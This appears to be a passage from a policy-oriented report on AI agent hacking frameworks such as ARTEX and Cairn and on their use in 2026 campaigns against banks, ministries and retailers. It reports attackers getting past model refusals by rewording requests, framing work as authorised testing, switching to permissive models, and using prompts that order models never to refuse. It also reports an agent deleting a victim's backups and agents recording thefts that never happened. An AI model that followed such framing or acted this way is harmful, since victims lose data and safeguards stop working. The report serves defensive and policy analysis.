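| 8 October | Autumn-27 withdraws the code |
| 17 October | The group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda starts its campaign |
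| 5 November | Check Point publishes what it found inside ten attackers' consoles |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its alert |
| End of November | CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issues its own |

### How ARTEX is built

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models an operator can connect to it. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives the model a command shell, a planner that breaks an intrusion into tasks for several agents, and a shared record of what they find. The operator types a target and a goal in ordinary language, then follows the work on a dashboard and can step in at any point.

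The agents work on several tasks at once, and the shared record lets one agent use what another has found. An agent that fails tries again or takes another route. *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (Fu, 2026) reports that Google's analysts saw ARTEX shorten a script that had caused an error because it was too large, then relaunch it within seconds. By contrast, the attacker Amazon investigated in early 2026 had moved on to another target when an exploit broke.

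ARTEX also builds on ScopeSentry, a scanning platform that Autumn-27 wrote earlier. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that Censys calls ScopeSentry widely used in China. ScopeSentry finds an organisation's online systems and checks them for flaws. ARTEX imports the results, so its agents can start with a map of the target.

Earlier scaffolds such as Villager and ARTEMIS had most of these parts. No public trial appears to have tested whether the shared record makes ARTEX more effective, so the evidence about its performance comes from real attacks.

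### The South Korean financial firms

ARTEX became notorious through attacks that took personal data from seven South Korean financial firms. Lianhe Zaobao's *韩国金融业接连遭黑客攻击 AI自主渗透工具浮出水面* puts the number of customers and staff affected at about 68,000, and the FBI later put it at about 67,000. Nearly all of them were at Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported about 40,000, and Shinhan Bank, which reported about 25,000. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) gives 119 for KB Kookmin Bank and 89 for Hana Bank. Two more banks detected attempts but confirmed no leaks.

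The attacker targeted systems for employees and business partners rather than online banking. Experts told The Korea Times that these systems had weaker security. One was a service that brokers use to check on loan applications. Some of the stolen records included customers' incomes and loan limits, which fraudsters can use to make a scam call convincing.

On 2 October researchers reported that some servers linked to the attacks displayed the title of an ARTEX console. Kiến Thức's *Vụ 7 tổ chức tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công* rightly cautioned that this did not prove that anyone had used the tool in the attacks, or that the attacker was Chinese. South Korea's Financial Security Institute then traced the addresses in Shinhan's logs and found signs of ARTEX. The attacker switched to a new address whenever a bank blocked the old one, but the methods, the flaws targeted and the data that ARTEX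 sent stayed the same, so investigators could treat the break-ins as one series.

The strongest evidence came from the attacker's own servers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, ties the attacks to one address, which hosted an ARTEX console and an open folder of files. Those files led to a second server with ARTEX's settings and records of the attacker's sessions with AI models. From this evidence, CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* summarises the findings.

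ARTEX found the flaws and broke into particular services, running mainly on a cheap DeepSeek model, v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code with two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that trade in Korean data, so the whole campaign cannot be credited to ARTEX. An official at the Financial Security Institute also stressed that a person had carried out the attacks with the help of AI, and that the AI had not started them by itself.

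Censys later found that the attacker's folders had been open to anyone since mid-August, TechRadar reports. That was about three weeks after ARTEX's release and seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report. File names in the folders suggested that the attacker was also targeting payment and gaming companies.

### Leaked keys and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft found other attackers using ARTEX from August onwards. The attackers' agents searched public code on GitHub for passwords and access keys that programmers had left there by mistake, then used the ones that worked to enter companies' cloud accounts and steal more keys. In one case the agents went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes.

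Victims' poor handling of passwords and keys accounted for much of that speed. According to Help Net Security, the security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new passwords and keys in public GitHub code in 2025, and about 64% of the valid ones it had found in 2022 still worked four years later. An attacker with a working key doesn't need to find a software flaw, and could have automated much of the search for keys without an AI agent.

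Speed helped much less when the attackers had to guess. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* describes an attack on 327 Microsoft email and office accounts in which ARTEX made up to 2,900 login attempts a minute and more than 111,000 in one day. Microsoft saw none succeed.

Storm-0940, which Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder goes through a supplier to reach its customers. The group got in through the Cloud Backup service of ConnectWise, an IT support provider, then tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers. That figure does not measure how many customers lost data. Microsoft says that in several cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours after choosing a target. The security firm Wiz has since seen the group pursue other software and IT suppliers.

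TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* reports that Microsoft has also linked ARTEX to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group best known for breaking into American telephone companies, and to Crystal Typhoon, which attacks government networks. The article also mentions data thefts from the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies, but says only that the unidentified attackers "apparently" used ARTEX among other tools.

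### How many organisations did Vapor Panda breach?

Vapor Panda is an espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 and links to China. In October 2026 it used a single ARTEX server to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike could follow the campaign closely because the server intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and agent transcripts.

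Accounts of how many organisations the group got into differ by a factor of about fifteen. The original report is CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations, where the group installed a hidden program for remote access, and found attempts to guess passwords at 12 or more others.

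The next day Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported about 140 compromised organisations. CrowdStrike had told CyberScoop that it had confirmed a compromise, or had moderate confidence of one, at roughly 70% of the targets. Kapko's 140 combines these confirmed and probable break-ins without distinguishing them in the headline. The confirmed figure is nine, which is a minimum because the group may have entered other networks without doing anything there that CrowdStrike could see. The true number could be far higher, but CrowdStrike gave no breakdown of the 140.

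Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the early press coverage cited confirmation from a victim or a government. It says CrowdStrike described extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely intrusion at a third country's, and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. Some support came later from Greece. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* reports that the head of the national cybersecurity authority blamed a known Chinese group for an attack on the Greek foreign ministry. CrowdStrike had described a break-in at an unnamed Greek government body, and the newspaper found the two cases similar.

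The Greek intrusion also shows how much the operator contributed. The operator gave the agent a stolen 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory, which contained login keys that probably nobody had replaced since. The agent quickly used these keys to read mailboxes, then combined what it found there with a second key to reach the internal network. The operator traced that second key to a 2024 leak.

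Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The ratio overstates the gain, since an agent may need many more commands than an expert to get the same result. Still, the operator did not have to type the commands and could pursue many victims at once. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers describes Vapor Panda as already sophisticated and now able to attack hundreds of organisations simultaneously.

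### Inside ten attackers' consoles

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) draws on the attackers' own records, which the company found on ten badly configured ARTEX servers. The servers' full databases were open to the internet, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Check Point's 2025 warning about HexStrike had relied heavily on forum posts. In the new report, Check Point reports that Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points, while other operators hardly did.

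IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describe three of the campaigns.

| Targets | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates for signing apps, of which three were usable |
| 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games | About five days | More than 190,000 sets of login data, of which perhaps 6,000 still worked |
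| Payment and cryptocurrency services | Four days | 230 reported security findings and no money |

In the cryptocurrency campaign, ARTEX worked on 292 objectives and produced 400,791 agent messages, about 70 a minute, without further prompts after the operator set the initial goals. Spider's Web adds that the operator let the agents look for more victims themselves after making nothing from the first attempts. Since that permission was an instruction, Check Point presumably counts it as part of setting the goals. In the iPhone campaign, the operator mostly asked about progress and which target was closest to being compromised.

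The agents found serious flaws and got into companies' databases, but they earned the cryptocurrency thief nothing. They sometimes mistook a server's normal reply for proof that they had stolen the money. ARTEMIS had made the same kind of mistake on the university network. Success is evidently harder to verify in a theft than in the practice tasks that Wei and colleagues used.

Check Point estimates that the models for the iPhone campaign cost $700 to $1,500. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, so the price was two to four cents per million, and each usable certificate cost the attacker about $230 to $500. If Vapor Panda paid similar rates, the 1.4 billion tokens that its planning agents read during one intrusion cost well under $100. At such prices attackers can afford a low success rate, as Zhuo and colleagues had predicted in February. In the gaming campaign, only about 3.3%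 of a tested sample of logins still worked, but that still left thousands of usable accounts.

Some of the victims were poorly protected. In the gaming campaign, the agents found servers that kept sensitive data in files anyone could download. The ten operators may also be unrepresentative, because they left their own databases open and so were probably less careful than the average attacker. More skilled operators might direct their agents more closely, as Vapor Panda's operators did, and choose better targets.

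### The models and the one that refused

The ten servers had mostly Chinese models, most often the fast, cheap Flash versions of DeepSeek. Three servers had American models configured. Check Point saw a model's safeguards interrupt the work only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models and carried on.

The refusal only briefly slowed one operator. ARTEX lets operators swap one model for another, so a developer's safeguards protect victims only while every comparable model has them. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công mạng* lists low cost, good performance and limited safety controls as the attractions of the Chinese models. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own hardware to save money, so even DeepSeek may have been unable to block it.

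### What the server counts show

Several organisations have searched the internet for ARTEX consoles, the web pages operators use to control their agents. UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* gives an early figure from Censys. AhnLab, a South Korean security company, published the first of the counts below.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
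| AhnLab, early October | Addresses with signs of ARTEX activity | About 600 |
| Censys, October | Consoles that anyone could open without a password | More than 800 |
| Censys, later count | Servers with a console visible from the internet | 1,465 |
| Check Point, early November | Live consoles visible from the internet | 1,608 |
| Check Point, early November | Servers that host or once hosted a console | 2,557 |

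Censys's later figure and Check Point's figure for live consoles differ by only about 10%, which different scanning dates could explain. Check Point's larger figure includes nearly 950 servers that were already offline or no longer visible. ARTEX was much more common than CyberStrikeAI, for which the Shadowserver Foundation found roughly 250 servers in late November. The rise since AhnLab's count suggests that use kept growing after the withdrawal, although the companies used different search methods.

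None of these numbers is a count of attackers, because a security tester, a student or a company checking its own network needs the same console as a criminal. TechRadar called about 1,500 of the servers malicious, but Censys's researcher Silas Cutler told TechCrunch that some may belong to authorised testers, according to UA.News. He also noted that ARTEX does not need to be open to the internet, so it is unclear why hundreds of operators had exposed theirs.

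Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 servers, about a tenth, also ran at least one other tool common in attacks, such as Cobalt Strike. This makes misuse more likely but doesn't prove it, because testers also buy Cobalt Strike. Only evidence that connects a server to a victim can prove an attack. CrowdStrike had such evidence for the Korean and Vapor Panda servers, and Check Point had it for the campaigns in the ten open databases.

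The counts also miss consoles behind firewalls, where a careful attacker would put them. Servers vary greatly in importance. Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations from a single controller, while another console may only have been used on a student's practice network.

### Withdrawal after 12,000 forks

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, Autumn-27 denied involvement in the attacks and wrote that the tool was for tests authorised by the target's owner. The project became closed-source, with no further public releases. UA.News reports that the plan was to supply paying customers instead. ThreatBook, the owner of CyberStrikeAI, now has a closed edition of ARTEX.

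The withdrawal did not affect existing copies. A Korean-language version had appeared the day before, and other developers published versions in more languages. Google and the FBI also mention ARTEX PRO, a commercial version. TechRadar describes AntiFox as a clone that attackers used to steal logins and enter victims' Amazon cloud accounts. Most of the 12,000 forks are probably idle, because making one takes a single click, but Check Point found that some people were still maintaining theirs. An attacker in November could therefore get a version of ARTEX that had improved since its author abandoned it.

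Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days after the withdrawal. The group may have downloaded the code earlier, in which case nothing Autumn-27 did in October could have stopped it. Withdrawal could only have stopped people who had not yet taken a copy and did not know where else to find one. Nobody knows how many such people there were, and the press coverage that followed CrowdStrike's report may have introduced ARTEX to as many new users as the withdrawal stopped. An earlier withdrawal would have done more. Someone could have found the attacker's open folders in mid-August, when far fewer people had the code, and taken them as a warning.

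UA.News reported in October that dozens of copies of ARTEX remained on code-sharing sites. GitHub has little reason under its 2021 policy to remove the copies it hosts, because attackers run ARTEX from their own servers. A stricter rule could let GitHub hide or delete every public copy on its site, but copies would remain in archives and on other sites.

People who keep copies of ARTEX online can argue that defenders need them. An agent accidentally took WorkOS customer data during a researcher's ARTEX test, and WorkOS now runs ARTEX against its own systems. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* repeats CrowdStrike's advice to search machines for the distinctive names that ARTEX leaves behind, and a defender with a copy can test whether an alarm detects those names. Because thousands of copies are already in circulation, deleting one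 mostly inconveniences people who would only attack systems with permission.

That last argument works better for an archived copy than for a maintained or translated one. Someone who only wants to build detection tools for the October version of ARTEX needs the code from that version. A fork that adds features and a new interface language attracts users who could not or would not use the original, and some of them will be criminals.

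### How much ARTEX added for attackers

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI stresses that ARTEX turns requests in ordinary language into technical instructions and that attacks with it move fast. According to Shivam, the FBI says several groups were misusing the tool by August. The alert is not fully independent evidence, because the three-hour figure comes from Microsoft and the count of more than 1,600 visible consoles matches Check Point's. The FBI does not name any group or government as responsible. It recommends reviewing every application that faces the internet, restricting management pages to trusted networks and giving shared applications no more access than they need.

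CISA emphasises in its alert that the attackers' methods are familiar, and Google calls the use of ARTEX and similar tools unsophisticated but effective. These judgements are consistent with the FBI's, because attackers can do more damage with old methods by using them faster and against more victims. UA.News notes that many of the attacks relied on weak or known passwords and accounts without a second login check. Meyers told ABC News that the tools had found no new kinds of flaw and that defenders know how to stop what the tools do.

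For an experienced group, then, the main gain was being able to handle more victims. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by operators using AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. These counts include attacks using other tools, and some of the increase probably came from investigators knowing what to look for after the Korean case.

A full takeover can still take days. Help Net Security describes Kaspersky's investigation of attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the intruders used CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and paused for two weeks. After they installed the agent, it mapped the network in about five hours, and a few days later it copied logins from several machines and exported a database in under an hour. Taking over the administrators' accounts took three to four days after the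 agent was installed. The three-hour cases are therefore probably among the fastest, and several of the quickest thefts began with a working password or key.

It is harder to establish how much ARTEX helps a beginner. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, told Fu that the Korean attacker was a complete novice, because a seasoned criminal would not need to ask an AI where to sell stolen data. He argued that someone at that level could not have carried out such an attack five years ago, and that ARTEX had raised the attacker into the range of elite hackers.

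Not knowing where to sell Korean records shows inexperience in selling data, which is a different skill from breaking into computers. The attacker had set up several servers and combined ARTEX with Claude Code and models from three or more companies, which takes some technical knowledge, though leaving the files open was careless. "Elite" also overstates the skill shown by break-ins at poorly protected side systems. The effect of ARTEX's release should be judged against what the same attacker could have done in September 2026 with only Claude Code and the other models, rather than against a novice of five years ago. Claude Code had been enough for RAND's novice.

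ARTEX probably added something even over that baseline. It coordinated many agents across many targets, kept their findings in one place and ran on models that seldom refused. Someone who wanted all of this from a general agent would have had to build part of it. The Check Point records show operators benefiting from those features, but they contain no comparable campaigns by the same people without ARTEX, so they can't show whether building a substitute would have taken an attacker an afternoon or several months.

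Google's researchers also expect the tools to improve quickly. Rohit Nambiar, a Google threat analyst, told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved, but Google has forecast noisy, almost fully autonomous attacks within one to three months and stealthier ones within three to six. The cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point reported already came close to the noisy kind, since its agents worked for four days and looked for victims themselves. Stealthier attacks would remove one of defenders' main advantages, because ARTEX currently favours speed over stealth and leaves traces that help them detect it.

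## Cairn and ordinary coding agents: break-ins without a purpose-built hacking tool

ARTEX's developer published it as software for penetration tests, so a rule about offensive security tools would clearly have covered it. It is less clear whether such a rule would have covered Cairn, a free, open-source framework. Its developer, who goes by le1xia0, describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving engine, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. From August to November 2026, attackers used Cairn against universities, retailers, defence organisations and payment companies. Other attackers broke into companies with the coding agents that programmers use every day.

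### How Cairn works

The operator gives Cairn a starting point, such as an organisation's web address, and a goal, such as administrator access. A model reviews the facts it has confirmed so far, picks one action and runs it. Cairn records the result as a new fact, and the cycle repeats until the model decides it has reached the goal, it runs out of options or the operator stops it. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* reports that single operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

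That loop is close to the act-and-observe loop that most agents use, with the addition of a running list of confirmed facts that several agents can share. Nothing in it is specific to hacking, so someone could also use it to trace a fault in a large program.

The standard prompts fit the developer's description less well, because they instruct the model never to refuse. Perhaps le1xia0 only wanted to stop models from giving up on hard problems, but the instruction would also help an intruder. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, quotes le1xia0's statement on X that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that any harmful use was not intended.

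### Five campaigns that used Cairn

Five security companies have documented Cairn in real attacks, mostly by examining what attackers had left open to the internet. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a campaign that it links, with moderate confidence, to Chinese intelligence-gathering. Amazon found a Cairn console with no password. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) reconstructed a card-theft campaign from an attacker's server that his employer, the Israeli firm Gambit Security, had recovered. In October, NorForge found more than 20 open consoles, which it tied to three criminal groups. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports the latest findings, from SOCRadar.

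| Who reported it | Targets | Scale | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Mostly chip-industry, defence and civil society organisations | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | 10 organisations |
| Amazon | Universities in East Asia | About 48 hours | One university, and probably a second |
| Gambit | Online retailers | 105 projects in six days | At least 27 companies |
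| NorForge, largest group | Company websites, mostly American, Japanese and Australian | More than 1,100 projects | More than 100 companies |
| SOCRadar | Payment and affiliate companies | 26 companies in nine days | Card data from three companies |

SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn extracted the card data. The scanning before that was the work of Strix.

The attackers in Palo Alto's report got into about half of their targets, those in Gambit's into roughly a quarter (if each project had a different target) and those in NorForge's into about a tenth. Preparation probably explains some of the difference. Palo Alto found that someone had added a company's remote-access addresses and shared passwords to one task before the agent started. The operator in Gambit's report first scanned retailers with Strix and passed some of the reports to Cairn. The most active attacker in NorForge's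 report wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and had the agents target more than 1,200 sites.

The attackers Palo Alto described also ran a private fork of Cairn, with a pack of exploitation skills that the public project lacks and added text presenting every job as authorised testing. Thirteen operations used the Chinese model GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the attackers tried on targets that had withstood Flash. None of the models refused. Nobody has tested how much the private pack contributed, so the ten break-ins can't all count as evidence of what the public version can do.

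Those break-ins relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, faulty login checks and old, publicly known flaws. At an American teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets but not the complexity of the methods. One person or a small team had targeted 19 organisations within two weeks.

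Amazon's case is the best evidence that Cairn's agents can do more than repeat known attacks. On 8 September the operator gave them a list of university addresses and told them to get control of a server. The agents spent about 16 hours on a database at one university and failed. At another, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff pages and research papers, tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over six hours, and failed. They finally got in through a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for AI-assisted medical imaging research.

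The agents took about 11 minutes to go from studying the program's interface to writing files in places where no user should be able to write. They gained full control of the server in a later session, so the headline of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* overstates their speed. The operator then connected the agents to a second university's network, which Amazon believes the attacker had entered through the same flaw.

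Amazon has high confidence that this was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix or mention of the flaw. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that MONAI Label's developers published a warning on 18 November and a fixed version on 22 November, more than ten weeks after the attack. The flaw was new but of a well-known type, and the developers advise users not to expose the program to untrusted networks. Amazon's finding therefore qualifies Unit 42's conclusion but does not overturn it.

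Snorre Fagerland, who led NorForge's research, was more impressed by the agents' technique. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. The agents reported breaking in after hours of trial and error. Fagerland told Reuters this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond attackers who only run other people's programs.

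Only about one in ten of the tasks NorForge examined reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that one ran for more than five days. The true success rate may be lower if NorForge relied on Cairn's own records, because the model itself marks the goal as met. ARTEX's agents had sometimes recorded thefts that never happened.

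The successful break-ins also varied in value. Reuters identified three of the best-known victims. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attackers had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier, and the farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign of access to sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took from the victims.

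### What the attacks cost

NorForge estimated that its most active attacker had used about $5,000 worth of model time, or $50 per successful break-in, which works out at about $4 per attempt. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* notes that NorForge had no usage records and that the estimate leaves out the campaign's other costs.

Gambit's "$25 a company" is the average cost of 101 scans, as @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* points out, and does not include the work after a scan. Sela estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on models over about seven weeks. Divided among the 27 companies breached in September, that is $440 to $670 each, but the true figure is lower because the campaign had hit at least tens of other companies since July. Even $670 a company is a small cost for an operator who took more than 600,000 unexpired card records.

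The campaign also took little human labour, though it was less automatic than Sela's "almost entirely unattended" suggests. The operator typed 1,951 prompts across 260 sessions with Hermes, a general-purpose open-source agent that ran the campaign and launched the other tools. That is about 7.5 prompts per session, most of them short. The light supervision also caused damage the operator may not have wanted. At a bicycle retailer, according to @IT, an agent cleaning up after itself deleted 180 database tables, including the administrator's backups.

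### Attacks with general agents

Attackers were using ordinary coding agents well before anyone released ARTEX. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies (Semafor, *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt*, 2025). A year later, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial programming tool, to break into seven organisations.

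Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes the most closely documented case. An attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's files and gave them to the research group OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker's requests were mostly vague, and Claude researched the targets, looked for possible flaws, wrote exploit code and collected the data.

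The logs show that the attacker broke into at least 14 companies. He carelessly asked Claude to edit a CV that included his full name. He had more trouble after the break-ins than during them, and nothing in the logs confirms that he made money from the stolen data.

Refusals hardly slowed him. Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data, and he usually got past them by rewording the request. He described his work as authorised testing or research, as thousands of real testers do. OALABS doubts that a model can reliably tell attackers from real testers. It also thinks broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models.

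Google's six-hour case involved more preparation. Its researchers found that a criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of other people's login details. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker assembled the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, with playbooks for scanning and collecting. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses when necessary. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours. But the attacker had written the playbooks beforehand, so those hours may leave out much of the skilled work.

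General agents also fail. In a campaign uncovered by Unit 42, a Chinese-speaking attacker ran Hermes with a DeepSeek model and sent it instructions over Telegram. The agent found targets, downloaded published exploits and launched attacks without further help. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that none of these attacks succeeded. In one session the agent found 84 servers running a vulnerable program, but only one looked open to attack, and its settings blocked the exploit. The attacker also tried more than 460 systems by hand and got into three. The failures may therefore reflect a poor choice of targets as much as any weakness in the agent.

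Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, finds that weaker attackers get limited results from AI and can't improve what they build, while skilled ones build highly effective platforms. The OALABS attacker fits this only partly, because he built no lasting platform but still got into 14 companies.

These cases, like RAND's experiment with a novice and Claude Code, weaken the claim that attackers depend on published hacking frameworks. Withholding every such framework would not have stopped the OALABS attacker, the Cursor group or the 2025 extortionist. But the cases don't show that general agents work as well as Cairn, because investigators learned of them through successful break-ins and seldom know how many earlier attempts there were.

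### Where a general tool becomes an offensive one

T3MP3ST, an open-source tool, guides coding agents such as Claude Code through the stages of a penetration test. *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the tool as a hazard and records no actual harm. Most of its hacking ability comes from the underlying agent, which is sold for programming.

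A rule based on a developer's stated purpose would therefore cover T3MP3ST and exempt Cairn, although attackers have used Cairn against hundreds of organisations. Such a rule would also encourage developers to describe their hacking tools vaguely.

A rule based on contents would look for exploits, attack instructions and connections to hacking programs. But much of the specialised material in these campaigns had been added to a general system. Palo Alto's attackers had their private skill pack, Google's attacker had playbooks, and Gambit's operator loaded Hermes with 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks. A ban on publishing such material could make it harder to find, but Cairn's loop and the general agents would still be available, and a capable model can write many of the instructions itself.

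NorForge judges Cairn by how it was used. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) quotes NorForge's description: "In this setting, Cairn is an AI-powered hacking system". That fits the consoles NorForge found, but a developer can't know before release how others will use a tool. Cairn's developer, le1xia0, could have known about the attacks once Gambit published its report on 22 September. After that, what le1xia0 did about them mattered more than the claim that Cairn was not designed for attacks.

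A publisher could also judge software by how much work remains before it can attack a live system. By this measure Cairn is an offensive tool, since an address and a one-line goal are enough to start an attack. But the OALABS attacker had to give Claude Code little more than that. The clearer difference is that Anthropic can make Claude refuse and can close accounts, while Cairn works with any model and instructs it not to refuse. That instruction is one of the few parts of Cairn that a reviewer could have objected to before anyone misused it.

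### Why attackers still choose frameworks

Even if general agents are enough, Cairn and ARTEX are popular partly because they spare attackers the work of building their own system. The attacker Google described put a substitute together within hours, but not everyone can. A group that Google links to China tried to design an automated penetration-testing framework with Gemini and did not succeed, although Google may have cut the work short by disabling the accounts involved. A published framework probably saves the most time for people who can run one but could not build one.

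Frameworks also make it easier to attack many targets at once. NorForge's most active attacker could start more than 1,100 projects and leave them running. Gambit's operator got 633 hours of Strix scanning done in 195 hours, an average of more than three scans at a time. Someone running several sessions of an ordinary coding agent has to start each one, notice when it stops and keep track of the findings. Attacking many targets at once is a great help to a card thief who will accept any shop, but of little use to an attacker who wants one particular company.

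Refusals are a good reason to avoid commercial agents tied to one company's models, but an attacker who wants a permissive model can use a general open-source agent, such as Hermes, without needing Cairn. Sela found that newer Claude models had refused the operator's requests, so Hermes ran on the older Opus 4.6. Hermes also accepts other models, including DeepSeek.

Some of the apparent preference may come from how investigators find attackers. Cairn and ARTEX have web consoles, and researchers can find exposed ones by scanning the internet. A coding agent in a terminal window has no web console to find. OALABS got its logs only because a server's owner noticed an intruder, and Unit 42 found the Hermes campaign because the agent had set up a file server badly. AI companies can see misuse of their own models but publish only some of it. Attacks with general agents could be more common than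 the published cases suggest.

Gambit's operator used Cairn and Hermes in the same campaign, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison in the field. But the two were used for different tasks and ran on different models, so the results can't show which was better at breaking in.

A controlled trial could separate these explanations. Testers of similar skill would attack the same practice networks with the same model, budget and deadline. Some would use Cairn, some would use an unmodified general agent, and some would use a general agent after spending a day writing their own playbooks. If the last group did as well as the Cairn group, Cairn's release would be saving attackers about a day's work. If Cairn did better only when each tester had dozens of targets, its advantage would lie in managing parallel attacks. Repeating the trial with a model that often refuses would show how much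 Cairn's prompts matter. The trial would have to record the testers' hours as well as their break-ins, because a framework that breaks into no more networks in the trial could still take less of each tester's time and so let one person attack ten times as many.

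## Vetted access, closed editions and the law

Anyone could get the ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI frameworks. Under gated release, a developer gives a tool or model only to users who have passed a check. Some companies now require the check for access to the scaffold, and others require it for access to the model that drives the scaffold. Many governments also have laws against supplying certain hacking tools, and most of these laws predate AI agents.

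### ThreatBook's closed service

ThreatBook moved CyberStrikeAI from open to gated release within two months of buying it. ThreatBook's *News Releases* dates the purchase to 30 September 2026 and the launch of RedAgents, its AI testing service, to 16 October. RedAgents offers closed editions of several frameworks, including CyberStrikeAI Pro and ARTEX Pro, and can send several AI red teams against a customer's systems at once. The free version of CyberStrikeAI stayed online for 41 days after the launch.

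ThreatBook gives only verified companies access to RedAgents and, Infosecurity Magazine reports, reserves the right to cut off a customer immediately for misuse. That right is of little use unless ThreatBook can see whose systems a customer is attacking, and the magazine mentions no such monitoring. If RedAgents runs on ThreatBook's own servers, customers have no copy to leak. Cobalt Strike's vetted buyers did have copies, which is how criminals were able to crack them. But hosting RedAgents would also give ThreatBook a record of the weaknesses in every customer's network, which would be valuable to an intruder.

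The closure did little to stop attackers. GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 forks, and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported four days later that independent forks were still available. CyberStrikeAI may remain in wide use, as ARTEX did after its author withdrew it. More than six weeks after that withdrawal, the Shadowserver Foundation counted over 4,200 servers running frameworks of this kind, and 87% of them ran ARTEX, though some of the servers belonged to authorised testers.

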